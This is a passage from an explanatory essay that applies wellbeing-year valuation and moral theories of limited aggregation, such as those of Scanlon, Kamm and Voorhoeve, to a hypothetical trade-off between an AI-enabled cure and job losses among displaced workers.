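A wellbeing year, or WELLBY, is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10, for one person for one year. Interviewers usually ask, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" If a counseling program raises ten people from 5 to 6 for two years, it produces 20 wellbeing years.

QALY weights and the value of a statistical life depend on what people choose, often between situations they have to imagine. As the Happier Lives Institute pointed out in *Estimating moral weights* (2020), people are bad at predicting how they will feel, and tend to exaggerate the effect of anything they can easily picture. Someone who imagines going deaf may think about the silence and forget that most of life would carry on. A wellbeing analyst instead compares the answers of people who have had the experience with those of people who have not. In the simplest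 version, the analyst estimates an equation like this one:

life satisfaction = a + b × unemployed + c × ln(income) + effects of age, education, family and so on

"Unemployed" is 1 for people who are out of work and 0 for everyone else, so b is the effect of unemployment on someone whose income stays the same, and c is the effect of one log unit of income. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) estimated such an equation from more than 1.2 million answers that Americans gave to Gallup between 2008 and 2017. Unemployment lowered the score by 0.66 points, and a log unit of income raised it by 0.40. A 20% pay cut is 0.223 log units, so it would lower the score by about 0.09 points, roughly a seventh of the effect of unemployment.

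HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* sets the UK government's recommended value of a wellbeing year at £13,000, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000, in 2019 prices. If a project raises people's life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, officials can count a benefit of £2,600 a year for each person. According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*, the low end comes from the official value of a QALY and the high end from research on what people would pay for more life satisfaction. In June 2026 a member of Parliament asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the guidance. She replied that the new Green Book had reaffirmed the importance of wellbeing (Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026)).

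### What unemployment does to life satisfaction

IZA World of Labor's *Unemployment and happiness* reports that employed Germans aged 20 to 60 were on average 1.3 points more satisfied than unemployed ones between 1984 and 2011. Some of that gap reflects lower income, and some may exist because unhappy people are more likely to lose a job or slower to find one.

Researchers have tried to separate the harm done by unemployment from the possibility that unhappy people are more likely to lose their jobs. *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy* (Winkelmann and Winkelmann, 1998) followed the same German men over several years and compared each man's satisfaction in and out of work, which removes any lasting differences in temperament. Unemployment still did a great deal of harm, far more than the loss of income explained. *Unemployment*, a related working paper by Winkelmann and Winkelmann, attributed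 85 to 93% of the harm to something other than money. *You're Fired! The Causal Negative Effect of Entry Unemployment on Life Satisfaction* (Kassenboehmer and Haisken-DeNew, 2009) looked at company closures, in which employees lose their jobs whatever their temperament, and found strongly negative effects for women in both East and West Germany.

The share of unemployment's harm that doesn't come from lost income may be smaller than these studies suggest. A worker who expects to earn less for a few months can live on savings, so his satisfaction may barely change. An analyst who relies on such short dips will conclude that money matters little. Knabe and Rätzel (2011), in *Quantifying the psychological costs of unemployment*, distinguished temporary from permanent changes in income and found non-income costs half as large as the standard method gives, which is still large. HM Treasury's *The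 Green Book (2026)* tells officials that unemployment lowers wellbeing by more than the loss of income alone would.

Wellbeing lost through unemployment recovers when people find work again, according to What Works Wellbeing's *Unemployment, (Re)employment and Wellbeing*, but young people and the long-term unemployed lose most and are most at risk of lasting damage. *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment*, a review of studies that followed people over time, also found fewer symptoms after re-employment, though the evidence was rated low in certainty. Older workers may take longer to recover. Thomas DeLeire and Ariel Kalil studied more than 11,000 Americans over 50 and found that those who lost a job involuntarily were substantially less satisfied for at least five years (On Wisconsin's *The Gray-Hair Pink-Slip Blues*).

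Most of these studies use yearly surveys, which miss the moment of job loss. *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets* (Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues, 2022) reports monthly surveys of German jobseekers, starting while they still had jobs they were likely to lose. Among people who lost jobs through mass layoffs or plant closures, life satisfaction fell in the first month of unemployment and did not recover over the following months. Their mood and sense of purpose did not change immediately.

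The result for mood fits earlier research that Lawes and colleagues review. Unemployed people feel sadder than employed people during the same activities, but they spend more of the day on activities they enjoy, and in several studies the two effects cancel out. People prompted by their phones at random moments reported being less happy at work than elsewhere. So the size of the workers' loss depends on whether wellbeing means feeling good or judging that one's life is going well. An analyst who measures only feelings might record almost no loss.

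### The release in wellbeing years

If each displaced worker in the reference case loses 0.5 points for three years, the loss across 100,000 workers is 150,000 wellbeing years. The 0.5 is roughly the average of one year of unemployment at the Gallup figure and two years at a little over 0.4.

To value the patients' extra years, the analyst needs one more number. The neutral point is the level of life satisfaction at which living longer is neither good nor bad for a person. The gain from saving a life is then

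wellbeing years gained = extra years × (life satisfaction in those years − neutral point) + grief avoided

If the patients would have a wellbeing of 7 out of 10, the gain before counting grief is 30,000 × (7 − neutral point). This is 210,000 wellbeing years if the neutral point is 0, 150,000 if it is 2, and 60,000 if it is 5. The concentrated version passes at 0, breaks even at 2 and fails at 5. Counting grief changes little, because if each death would take one wellbeing year from each of four relatives, preventing 2,000 deaths adds only 8,000 wellbeing years.

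The workers' loss could easily be larger. The Gallup figure for unemployment holds income constant, so an analyst who bases the 0.5 points on it should add the effect of lower pay. Kaiser and Lepinteur averaged nine studies and found that one more log unit of income goes with 0.16 standard deviations more wellbeing. That is about 0.3 points if a standard deviation is 1.9 points, as in one large Swedish study. At that rate, the workers' loss of 223,000 log units of income is equivalent to 67,000 wellbeing years. Adding this raises the total loss to 217,000 wellbeing years, and the release then does more harm than good even with a neutral point of 0.

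Unemployment also seems to make life worse for people who keep their jobs. *New measures of the costs of unemployment* (Helliwell and Huang, 2011) found that a rise of one percentage point in local unemployment lowers their wellbeing about as much as a 4% fall in household income. In a workforce of 100, one person's unemployment would therefore affect the other 99 as much as a combined loss of about four log units of income, which lowers their total wellbeing by 1.2 points for as long as it lasts. If every displaced worker spends a year unemployed, other workers lose about 120,000 wellbeing years, almost as much as the displaced workers do. The estimate is uncertain because places with high unemployment tend to have other problems too.

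In the spread version, the households lose 200,000 log units, or 60,000 wellbeing years at 0.3 points each, so the release passes with a neutral point of 0 or 2 and breaks even at 5. The main uncertainty is how strongly money affects wellbeing. The Swedish study, which the Happier Lives Institute used in its 2020 estimates, followed lottery winners for 5 to 22 years after their win. A prize large enough to double annual income for 20 years raised life satisfaction by about 0.5 points, or 0.73 per log unit. This is better evidence than a survey comparison because chance decides who wins. At 0.73 points, the households lose about 147,000 wellbeing years, and the release only just passes with a neutral point of 2.

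A British official who used the standard £13,000 per wellbeing year would reject the release. At that price, about $16,900, a $12 billion loss equals some 710,000 wellbeing years, more than three times the largest possible gain. Updating the 2019 price for inflation would narrow the gap but not close it. The result is so different because, if a log unit of income is worth 0.3 points, taking small sums from people on $60,000 destroys only one wellbeing year per $200,000. HM Treasury warns that wellbeing values are very sensitive to the estimated effect of income, and here a developer could reverse the verdict by switching from one defensible conversion to the other. The guidance also says that the method is poorly suited to changes too small to register in a survey. A loss of $120 here lowers life satisfaction by about 0.0006 points, which no survey could detect.

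### Where the neutral point lies

*Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight survey results, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. The table applies some of them to the reference case, with losses of 150,000 and 60,000.

| Neutral point | Where it comes from | Patients' gain | Concentrated version | Spread version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
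| 0 | Bottom of the scale | 210,000 | Passes | Passes |
| 0.56 | 70 people in Ghana and Kenya: point at which life is worse than dying | 193,200 | Passes | Passes |
| 1.26 | 79 people in the UK: point at which life is no longer worth living | 172,200 | Passes | Passes |
| 2 | 75 people in the UK: trades between length and quality of life | 150,000 | Breaks even | Passes |
| 2.39 | 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the UK: choices between policies that save lives | 138,300 | Fails | Passes |
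| 5 | Middle of the scale | 60,000 | Fails | Breaks even |
| 6.05 | 101 people, probably in the UK: lowest acceptable level for an extra year | 28,500 | Fails | Fails |

Most of the samples are tiny, and much of the disagreement comes from how the questions are worded. On average, people in a pilot for Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys* placed "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" at 5.3, but were indifferent between being alive and being dead at 1.3.

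One argument for setting the neutral point at 5 is that someone who is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied seems to have a life that is neither good nor bad. But average life satisfaction in Kenya was about 4.4 when the Happier Lives Institute made its estimates, so saving an average Kenyan from malaria would count as harming him, and few people would accept that. Layard and his co-authors have used 0, which never makes saving a life count as harmful. But nobody can report less than 0, so even a life of constant agony would count as worth extending.

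Dupret and Plant regard any number between 0 and 5 as somewhat arbitrary, but they suggest how people might reasonably arrive at 2. If wellbeing is happiness, the neutral point is the level of life satisfaction at which a person would be neither happy nor unhappy on balance, and respondents may believe that level is about 2. If wellbeing is a person's own judgment of her life, she may be entitled to decide when it is no longer worth continuing.

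The question for the patients is whether they would rather live than die, so surveys that ask about death are more relevant than those that ask about dissatisfaction. Most of the neutral points from the surveys about death fall between about 0.5 and 2.5. Release is better throughout that range in the spread version if a log unit of income is worth 0.3 points, but the concentrated version breaks even in the middle of the range. A developer could ask patients directly, though people who badly want a cure would probably put their neutral point close to 0.

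Some philosophers would also make the gain depend on the patient's age. On one view, the harm of death is all the wellbeing a person misses. On another, the harm is smaller for young children because they have little psychological connection to their future selves. The Happier Lives Institute estimated that preventing the death of a child under five was worth 154 times as much as doubling someone's consumption for a year on the first view, and 33 times as much on the second. The choice of view hardly affects the gain for 50-year-old patients, but it would matter a great deal for a cure for a disease of infancy.

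### Trusting the answers

The totals also depend on accepting people's own reports. Someone who has lived with hardship for years may say 7 because she has stopped expecting better, and two people who both say 6 may not mean the same thing. One reason to take the answers seriously is that they predict behavior. Kaiser and Lepinteur note that people who report less satisfaction with a job or a home are more likely to leave it.

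The analyst also has to assume that the steps on the scale are equal, so that going from 3 to 4 is as large an improvement as going from 7 to 8. Kaiser and Lepinteur tested this by asking people in the US and the UK to place the numbers 0 to 10 along a line according to how far apart they felt. Just over a third of those who passed the attention and comprehension checks said they meant the steps to be equal, and most of the others departed only slightly from equal spacing. On an index from 0 for equal steps to 1 for the most uneven scale possible, the average was 0.17.

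Small departures from equal spacing still matter when the totals are close. Suppose the neutral point is 2 and the step from 6 to 7 is only 80% as large as the others. The workers, who fall from 7 to 6.5, lose 120,000 instead of 150,000, while the patients gain 144,000, so the concentrated version passes. If that step is 20% larger than the others, the workers lose 180,000 and the patients gain 156,000, so the concentrated version fails. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that published results are also sensitive to spacing. Unemployment lowered wellbeing under any plausible spacing, but the harm was equivalent to losing between about two log units of income, an 86% fall, and about five.

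This method counts a point of life satisfaction the same whoever gains it, but it values a year of life more for people who are more satisfied. If the patients had chronic depression and a life satisfaction of 4 instead of 7, saving them would be worth 60,000 wellbeing years with a neutral point of 2, and the concentrated version would fail. An analyst who finds this unfair could assign every patient the same life satisfaction, but that would override the self-reports the method relies on.

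### Whether cures can make up for lost work

In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo, a writer with a background in biology, argues that many technology leaders misunderstand why people are hostile to AI when they hope that curing cancer will win the public over. She thinks people fear becoming unnecessary, which no cure can fix, because jobs give them agency, status, belonging and a sense of control as well as pay. She cites a poll in which Americans strongly preferred new well-paid jobs to direct income support as a response to AI. She leaves open whether AI will cure cancer or cause mass unemployment, but argues that the promise of cures would not be worth the "permanent deprecation of most humans' existence."

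Research on unemployment supports her view that people who lose their jobs lose more than a paycheck. In 1982 the psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that paid work also gives people a structure for the day, contact beyond the family, a shared purpose, status, identity and regular activity. The German monthly survey only partly supports this, since people's life satisfaction fell and stayed low but their sense of purpose did not drop. However, the researchers measured only the first months of unemployment, among people who already expected to lose their jobs.

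Not everyone without a job suffers this way, which counts against her argument. Winkelmann and Winkelmann found no similar effect for people who were neither working nor looking for work. In 2014 the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb reported that unemployed Germans became substantially more satisfied when they retired, although they had no job before or after. Retirement gave them a respectable reason not to work. If losing work hurts mainly because others expect people to have a job, it might hurt less in a society where many people don't have one. But a 25-year-old whom no employer will ever need has neither the past career nor the pension that retirees usually have.

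Another reply to Teslo is that a patient who dies at 50 also loses all agency, status and purpose, while a displaced worker usually keeps her friends and family and may find another job. Teslo's argument is therefore a reason to give job losses more weight without giving cures less.

It is stronger at the scale she has in mind than in the reference case. Suppose 100 million Americans, more than half the workforce, permanently lose their work, and each loses 0.66 points. The loss would be 66 million wellbeing years every year. Cancer kills roughly 600,000 Americans a year. If a cure gave each of them 15 more years at 7 out of 10, the yearly gain would be 63 million wellbeing years with a neutral point of 0 and 45 million with a neutral point of 2, less than the loss either way. If heart disease, which kills slightly more people, were cured as well, the combined gain would exceed the loss at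 both neutral points, and patients in other countries would benefit too.

Life satisfaction may not capture everything Teslo cares about. If people without work got used to it and rated their lives at 7 again, a wellbeing analyst would record no further loss, even though those people might still have less control over their lives than before. Anyone who thinks control matters for its own sake would have to value it separately, and could not use life satisfaction surveys to work out how much it is worth.

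## Whether many small losses can outweigh a life

Almost every method so far, whether it counts dollars, log units of income, QALYs or wellbeing years, multiplies each person's loss by the number of people. Enough small losses can therefore outweigh any number of deaths, even if each loss is too small for a survey to detect. Many people find this unacceptable, and Oregon met that objection when it tried to ration health care using this kind of calculation.

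### Oregon's list

In the late 1980s Oregon planned to offer Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, to more residents and pay for this by covering fewer treatments. According to Coffman's history of the reform, the legislature had realized in 1987 that it had no sound method for deciding where the money should go. A commission of doctors, other health workers and members of the public set out to rank hundreds of treatments, and the state would cover as many as it could afford, starting at the top.

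The commission began with cost-effectiveness. Under the traditional theory, Hadorn explains in *Oregon priority setting process*, analysts divide the cost of each service by its expected health benefit. The resulting 1990 list ranked capping teeth above surgery for appendicitis, which can kill a patient within days.

A hypothetical example shows how small benefits to many people can outrank saving a life. Suppose capping a tooth costs $40 and raises the patient's health weight by 0.08 for four years. That is a gain of 0.32 QALYs, at $125 per QALY. Removing an inflamed appendix costs $6,000 and gives a young patient 47 more healthy years, at about $128 per QALY, so the tooth caps rank higher. For the price of one operation, the state can cap 150 teeth and gain 48 QALYs instead of 47.

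After a public outcry, the commission changed its method. It sorted treatments into general categories, using public input and its own judgment, then ranked them within each category by their effect on health and how well they worked, using cost only to break ties. The legislature decides how far down the list to fund but cannot change the order. The federal government then rejected the plan because, according to HHS's *Rejection of Oregon's Comprehensive Waiver* (1992), the ranking would discriminate against disabled people. Oregon later won approval for a revised plan, and Coffman estimates that about 1.5 million people have gained coverage.

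Oregon's Medicaid ranking is weaker evidence against cost-effectiveness analysis than its fame suggests. In *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, Tengs, Meyer and colleagues compared the state's lists with published economic studies and found almost no relationship for the 1990 list (a rank correlation of −0.08). Poor data may therefore explain many of the strange rankings. But better data would only have moved tooth caps further down the list, and some number of them would still have outweighed a life.

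### Claims too small to count

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon gives an example against adding up many people's small losses to outweigh one person's large one. Jones, a technician at a television station, is trapped in the transmitter room under equipment that has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. If they wait an hour for the match to end, his injury will get no worse, but the shocks will continue. Scanlon thinks they must free him at once, however many people are watching.

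Under Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and only individuals can object to a principle. Jones can object to an hour of agony, and a viewer can object to missing 15 minutes of football, but nobody can object to the viewers' total disappointment because nobody experiences it. Similarly, nobody in the spread version loses $12 billion, so a household can object only to losing $120, while a patient can object to losing 15 years of life.

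Comparing people one at a time is harder to defend when their individual losses are closer in size. Most people think that preventing 1,000 cases of paralysis can matter more than preventing one death, although no paralyzed person loses as much as the person who dies. Scanlon knew that his theory struggled with such cases. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang, 2024) quotes his later admission that he was "under no illusion that I had solved the problem of aggregation."

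The philosopher Frances Kamm argued that some benefits should play no part in a decision about who lives. Kneer and Viehoff retell her example in *Partial Aggregation*. A doctor has enough medicine to save either A or B from a fatal illness. If she saves B, she will have enough left over to cure C's sore throat. Kamm thinks the doctor should still give A and B equal chances, for instance by flipping a coin. The sore throat is bad for C, but A shouldn't lose his chance to live because of it. Kamm calls the cure of the sore throat an irrelevant good.

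Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, combined these judgments in a rule. It is the most widely discussed form of limited aggregation, the view that many small losses can add up against a large one only if each is serious enough to compare with it. The rule has five steps:

1. Everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if the decision maker cannot satisfy them all.
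3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off she would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
5. The decision maker should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, counting stronger claims for more.

Step 4 needs a way to tell which claims are strong enough. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, suggests imagining that one has the weaker claim and cares about one's own interests as much as morality permits. The claim is relevant if one could then rightly put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim. Someone about to lose the use of her legs may spend her own money on preventing this rather than on saving a stranger's life, so paralysis is relevant to death, and enough cases of it can outweigh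 a death. Someone with a headache is not permitted to let a stranger die to get rid of it, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death.

Kneer and Viehoff tested whether people's judgments follow this pattern by asking when a person may put herself first and which harms should count in a choice between strangers. Answers to the two questions were not significantly correlated. Voorhoeve's test may still be a good reason for choosing a particular cutoff for which harms count, but it probably doesn't explain the cutoff most people use.

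### The release under the rule

In the spread version, most people would think it wrong to keep $120 rather than use it to save a stranger's life. The households' claims are therefore irrelevant, and the patients should take priority whether 100 million households pay or 100 billion. The calculation using the charities' exchange rates favored the households because it added up all their losses.

In the concentrated version, a displaced worker loses $120,000 over ten years. Few people think morality requires someone on $60,000 a year to give up that much to save one stranger, so the worker's claim is probably relevant, and the number of people on each side matters. There are 50 workers for every patient, so the workers win unless a patient's claim is more than 50 times as strong as a worker's. At Coefficient Giving's rate of 2 log units of income per healthy year, a worker loses the equivalent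 of 1.1 healthy years. A patient stands to lose 15, about 13 times as much. Step 3 also gives extra weight to the claims of people who would be worse off, and dying at 50 is worse than taking a pay cut. The patients would win if that weight made their claims almost four times as strong. If a healthy year is instead valued by spreading the official US value of a life over 40 years, an extra weight of about 1.3 would be enough.

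The Netherlands applies a version of limited aggregation in its health service. Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) explain that, under the Dutch authority's rules, people who lose less than 0.1 QALY a year to illness have no claim on money that could save lives. For heavier burdens, the authority accepts treatments costing up to €20,000, €50,000 or €80,000 per QALY, depending on severity. At Coefficient Giving's rate, a worker in the concentrated version loses the equivalent of 0.11 QALY a year, just above the Dutch cutoff. At the rate implied by the US value of a life, the loss is about 0.04, well below it. The Dutch cutoff applies to illness, so a developer would have to extend it to cover lost pay, and its choice of exchange rate would then determine whether the losses of 100,000 workers counted at all. A household in the spread version loses about 0.001 QALY at the higher of these two estimates,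 so its loss would not count at either rate.

The same $12 billion could also fall on a million households that lose $12,000 each. Losses become relevant somewhere between $120 and $120,000, and at that point the verdict could switch from release to withholding even though the total loss is the same. On Voorhoeve's test, that point is the largest sum a person must give up to save a stranger. Anyone with savings faces this question in practice, since GiveWell roughly estimates that $10,000 can prevent two deaths from malaria. Most people who could afford to give $5,000 don't. If they are entitled to keep it, losses of $5,000 are relevant.

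The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that public health systems treat minor ailments, and few people complain that the money should go to the dying. Voorhoeve replies that a cold can turn into a dangerous lung infection, so treating millions of colds prevents some serious illness. He adds that taxpayers may be willing to pay more for a system that covers minor ailments, in which case treating them takes nothing from dying patients. In Oregon's Medicaid program, by contrast, the people who used the services were not the main people paying for them, so tooth caps and appendectomies competed for the same money.

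Small losses of income can also have serious consequences for a few people. At Broughel and Viscusi's rate, the $12 billion loss causes about 120 deaths. These 120 people have claims about as strong as the patients', and they count under Voorhoeve's rule, but the 2,000 patients outnumber them. In both versions, the rule also doesn't account for the fact that the developer would cause the loss of pay, because Voorhoeve considers only cases in which someone relieves harms that arise naturally.

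### Small steps and extra options

Norcross (1997) argues in *Comparing Harms* that anyone who accepts that many smaller harms can sometimes outweigh a larger one must also accept that enough mild headaches can outweigh a death. In his argument, one death is less bad than some large number of mutilations, which is less bad than a much larger number of slightly milder injuries, and so on through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. The conclusion follows if "less bad than" is transitive, meaning that A is less bad than C whenever A is less bad than B and B is less bad than C.

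The same chain can run through losses of pay:

| Loss per household | Households | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120,000 | 100,000 | $12 billion |
| $12,000 | 2 million | $24 billion |
| $1,200 | 40 million | $48 billion |
| $120 | 800 million | $96 billion |

Suppose someone thinks that losses of $120,000 for 100,000 workers outweigh 2,000 deaths. She may also think that an outcome gets worse if each household loses a tenth as much but 20 times as many households lose. Applying this second view three times, it follows that losses of $120 for 800 million households outweigh 2,000 deaths. If 20 times as many households seems too few at any step, she can choose a larger number and reach a similar conclusion.

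Norcross considers two ways to resist the argument. The first is to deny a link in the chain, perhaps by insisting that one death is worse than any number of lesser harms. He doubts that anyone who thinks about it believes one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. The second is to deny that "better than" is transitive. In response, he imagines the driver of a runaway trolley who must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. If each of these is better than one of the others and worse than the third, every choice is wrong, because a better one is always available. Norcross adds that it is sometimes reasonable to raise speed limits, which makes life a little more convenient for many people but kills a few.

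Norcross addressed this argument to consequentialists, who rank outcomes and think it is always permissible to bring about the best one. Defenders of limited aggregation can agree that 800 million small losses make a worse outcome than 2,000 deaths and still think it wrong to let 2,000 people die to prevent the losses. They also think that whether a claim counts depends on what it competes with, so the comparisons in the chain need not combine into one ranking.

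Joe Horton and other critics reply that this makes choices inconsistent. Voorhoeve discusses an example in which a decision maker can save either a billion people from losing a finger or 1,000 people from paralysis. Suppose losing a finger is relevant to paralysis but not to death, and the billion lost fingers outweigh the 1,000 cases of paralysis. If the decision maker then learns that she could instead save one person from dying, the fingers no longer count, and she should prevent the 1,000 cases of paralysis, which also outweigh the one death. Adding an option that she won't choose has reversed her choice between the other two. She would even have a duty to find out whether she could save the dying person, although she wouldn't save him.

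Voorhoeve answers that ordinary morality sometimes works in the same way. For example, a man with a spare room would rather live alone and is not obliged to take in an asylum seeker. Then an old friend, whose hospitality he promised years ago to return, asks to stay. He can't refuse just to protect his privacy, but he can refuse in order to give the room to an asylum seeker. The friend's request changes what he should do, even though he turns the friend down. The example shows that such a pattern can be reasonable, but it is harder to accept from an organization that makes many decisions, because the results could depend on whether managers consider two products together or separately.

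Groups that contain people with different losses create another problem. *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin, 2017) describes a choice between one dying person in group A and ten people facing severe impairment in group B. Suppose B narrowly wins. Now one person with a mild impairment joins A, and a billion people with the same impairment join B. The billion don't count, because a mild impairment is too small to weigh against the death in A. The newcomer in A may count, because the worst loss in B is a severe impairment, and he could tip the decision to A. B could therefore lose even though it gained a billion people and A gained one.

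*Relevance Rides Again?* (Van Gils and Tomlin, 2020) develops a version of limited aggregation that avoids this result by matching claims in stages. The decision maker first cancels the strongest claims against the opposing claims that are relevant to them, then does the same with whatever remains. The billion mild impairments can now outweigh the one. But C's sore throat can also determine whether A or B lives, because it is the only claim left once the two deaths cancel out. Kneer and Viehoff tested a similar case, with one dose of antidote, two women dying of snakebite and a husband with a headache. They found that people reject such tiebreakers as robustly as they judge that headaches cannot outweigh a life. If the patients' and workers' claims in a release came out almost equal, matching in stages would make the decision depend on the $120 losses of other households.

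### Before anyone knows who will fall ill

Those who want to count small losses can also argue that a few deaths may begin as a risk to many people. Suppose nobody yet knows who will need the cure. Each household in the spread version then pays $120 for a 1 in 50,000 chance that the cure will save one of its members. That chance is worth $284 at the official value of a statistical life, so every household expects to gain. No household has a complaint, and nobody has to add one household's loss to another's.

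Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends *ex ante* contractualism, which judges policies by the prospects they give each person beforehand. In one of his examples, a virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Someone who cared only about one particular child could reasonably choose the riskier vaccine for her, whichever child she was. Frick therefore thinks doctors can justify that choice to each child, even though about 1,000 will die.

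Judging by prospects makes the number of households matter again. If the same 2,000 patients came from a billion households, each household's chance of being saved would be 1 in 500,000. At the official value of a life, that chance would be worth about $28, less than the $120 each household would pay. The release passes this test only if fewer than about 237 million households pay. If the decision maker looks at outcomes instead, Voorhoeve's rule favors the patients however many households there are.

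In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) uses risk to connect headaches to death. He thinks most people accept that it is better for five million people to each run a one in a million risk of dying than to each have a moderate headache for a day. Most also accept that one death is better than five million people each running that risk, since about five of them would die. Together these judgments imply that one death is better than five million headaches.

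Critics of judging by prospects reply that, with 100 million households, it is practically certain that close to 2,000 people will need the cure. If the developer withholds it, each of them loses 15 years of life, and their deaths are no less bad because nobody could name them in advance. Frick accepts that it matters whether the victims can be identified. He thinks that if the doctors knew which 1,000 children the riskier vaccine would fail to protect, they should use the one that saves everyone. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, notes that this gives moral importance to irrelevant information about identity. Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that judging by prospects has other implications contractualists would find very hard to accept, and that they should judge by outcomes instead.

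Judging by outcomes also has drawbacks. If no number of saved minutes can outweigh a death, it would be wrong to build a new road that shortens millions of journeys and will kill one driver. Suikkanen proposes comparing both the harm people eventually suffer and the risks they have had to live with.

The argument from risk works less well once people know their own chances, as does the insurance that households could arrange against job loss. A patient who is already ill has as much at stake when the developer judges by risk as when it judges by outcomes, so the argument suits prevention better than cures. A paralegal with a 1 in 50 chance of losing $120,000 has an expected loss of $2,400, in return for a chance of being saved worth about $284. The release makes her prospects worse, so she has a complaint even if the policy improves the average household's prospects.

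Judging a practice by people's prospects can also leave those it harms without compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that this approach can't explain why victims of a useful but risky practice should receive reasonable compensation. On this approach, a worker whose prospects were good when the developer released the system would have no complaint after losing her job.

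The result is even stranger if an analyst discounts claims by their probability and then applies Voorhoeve's rule. The cheap screening test gives each of 100 million people an expected gain of about two and a half hours of healthy life. That gain is tiny next to a lost career, so none of the 100 million claims would count, and the analyst would favor the workers even though the test would save 2,000 lives. Kelleher sees tiny risks as a reason to follow Kamm and ask whether the good at stake is relevant, not whether the claim is. On that approach the 100 million claims would count, because life is relevant to a career however small each person's chance of dying.

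### What the public prefers

Defenders of limited aggregation often appeal to common sense, so researchers have tried to find out how many people share their view. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64% thought that enough cases of paralysis could outweigh one death but that no number of headaches could. Another 31% thought neither could, and 4% thought both could. People interested in the problem were probably more likely to respond.

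Luptakova and Voorhoeve asked a representative sample of 389 people in the UK to advise a health service that could fund only one of two programs. One would cure 100 people of a fatal disorder, and the other would cure 100 people of either paralysis or a mildly uncomfortable nail disease. People who chose to cure the fatal disorder then said how many patients the other program would have to cure to be equally good, or that no number would be enough. Even when the groups were the same size, 44% did not always give priority to the more serious condition, which surprised the researchers. Among the rest, more than half gave answers that fit limited aggregation, and only a fifth (about 11% of the whole sample) were willing to add up benefits without limit.

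Some people think no number of lesser harms can outweigh a worse one, even when the lesser harms are serious. Kneer and Viehoff asked 77 Americans how many patients with a lesser condition a hospital would have to treat before it should choose them over ten patients with appendicitis. For a small cyst that hurts about once a month, 94% said no number would be enough, and 68% said the same for a growth that causes constant and often severe headaches. People with these views might also think no number of lost careers can outweigh a life. Philosophers who defend adding up harms, including Derek Parfit and John Broome, think we shouldn't trust our intuitions about very large numbers.

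In other surveys, researchers use a method called the person trade-off to study whether people would rather concentrate a fixed amount of health on a few patients or spread it across many. They might ask how many people one program would have to give ten extra years each to be as good as another that gives 100 people one extra year each. Someone who cares only about the total would answer ten. People who give a higher number prefer to spread the gains, and people who give a lower number prefer to concentrate them.

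Rodríguez‐Míguez and Pinto‐Prades (2002), in *Measuring the social importance of concentration or dispersion of individual health benefits*, proposed a formula that allows for both preferences:

social value of a gain of t years = a × e^(−b × t) × t^c

The numbers a, b and c come from people's answers. Depending on b and c, the value of an extra year can first rise with the size of the gain and then fall, or do the reverse. In a pilot with 61 Spanish students, people preferred to concentrate small gains and to spread gains of more than about 9.1 years. *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* (Fang, Su and Wu, 2025) lists other estimates of this threshold: about one year in Norway, 2.6 years in the UK and six months in Denmark.

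Their own survey of 500 Chinese adults found the opposite pattern. Respondents compared gains of 1, 2, 5, 20 and 50 years per person with a gain of ten years per person, for the same total. When the gain was one year, 89% preferred to spread the total across more people. When it was 20 years, 78% preferred to concentrate it on fewer people. The fitted formula put the switch from spreading to concentrating at 4.6 years. The survey's design may explain part of this pattern. The researchers noticed that people tended to choose the larger numbers in drop-down menus. That habit alone would push the results towards this pattern, because a larger number counted as a preference for spreading when the gains were small and for concentrating when they were large. Answers about the largest gains were also unstable when people retook the survey two weeks later.

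*A Systematic Review of Elicitation Methods for Distributional Preferences in Healthcare* (2026) covers 13 studies with 6,799 participants, all of which used the person trade-off, and concludes that evidence on the threshold is sparse. This uncertainty matters for the workers because their loss, equivalent to 1.1 healthy years at Coefficient Giving's rate, is above the Danish and Norwegian thresholds but below the British and Spanish ones. The surveys also cover gains in health, not losses of pay.

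A preference for concentrating gains differs from limited aggregation because it still allows enough small gains to outweigh a life. Suppose the value of a gain rises with the square of its size, so that doubling the gain makes it four times as valuable. Two and a half hours of life is about 1/50,000 of a patient's 15 years, so it would take 2.5 billion people gaining two and a half hours each to match one patient, rather than the 50,000 needed if value rose in proportion to size. The people who told Luptakova and Voorhoeve that no number of nail infections could outweigh a life would reject that formula too.

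## What is owed to displaced workers, and who may decide

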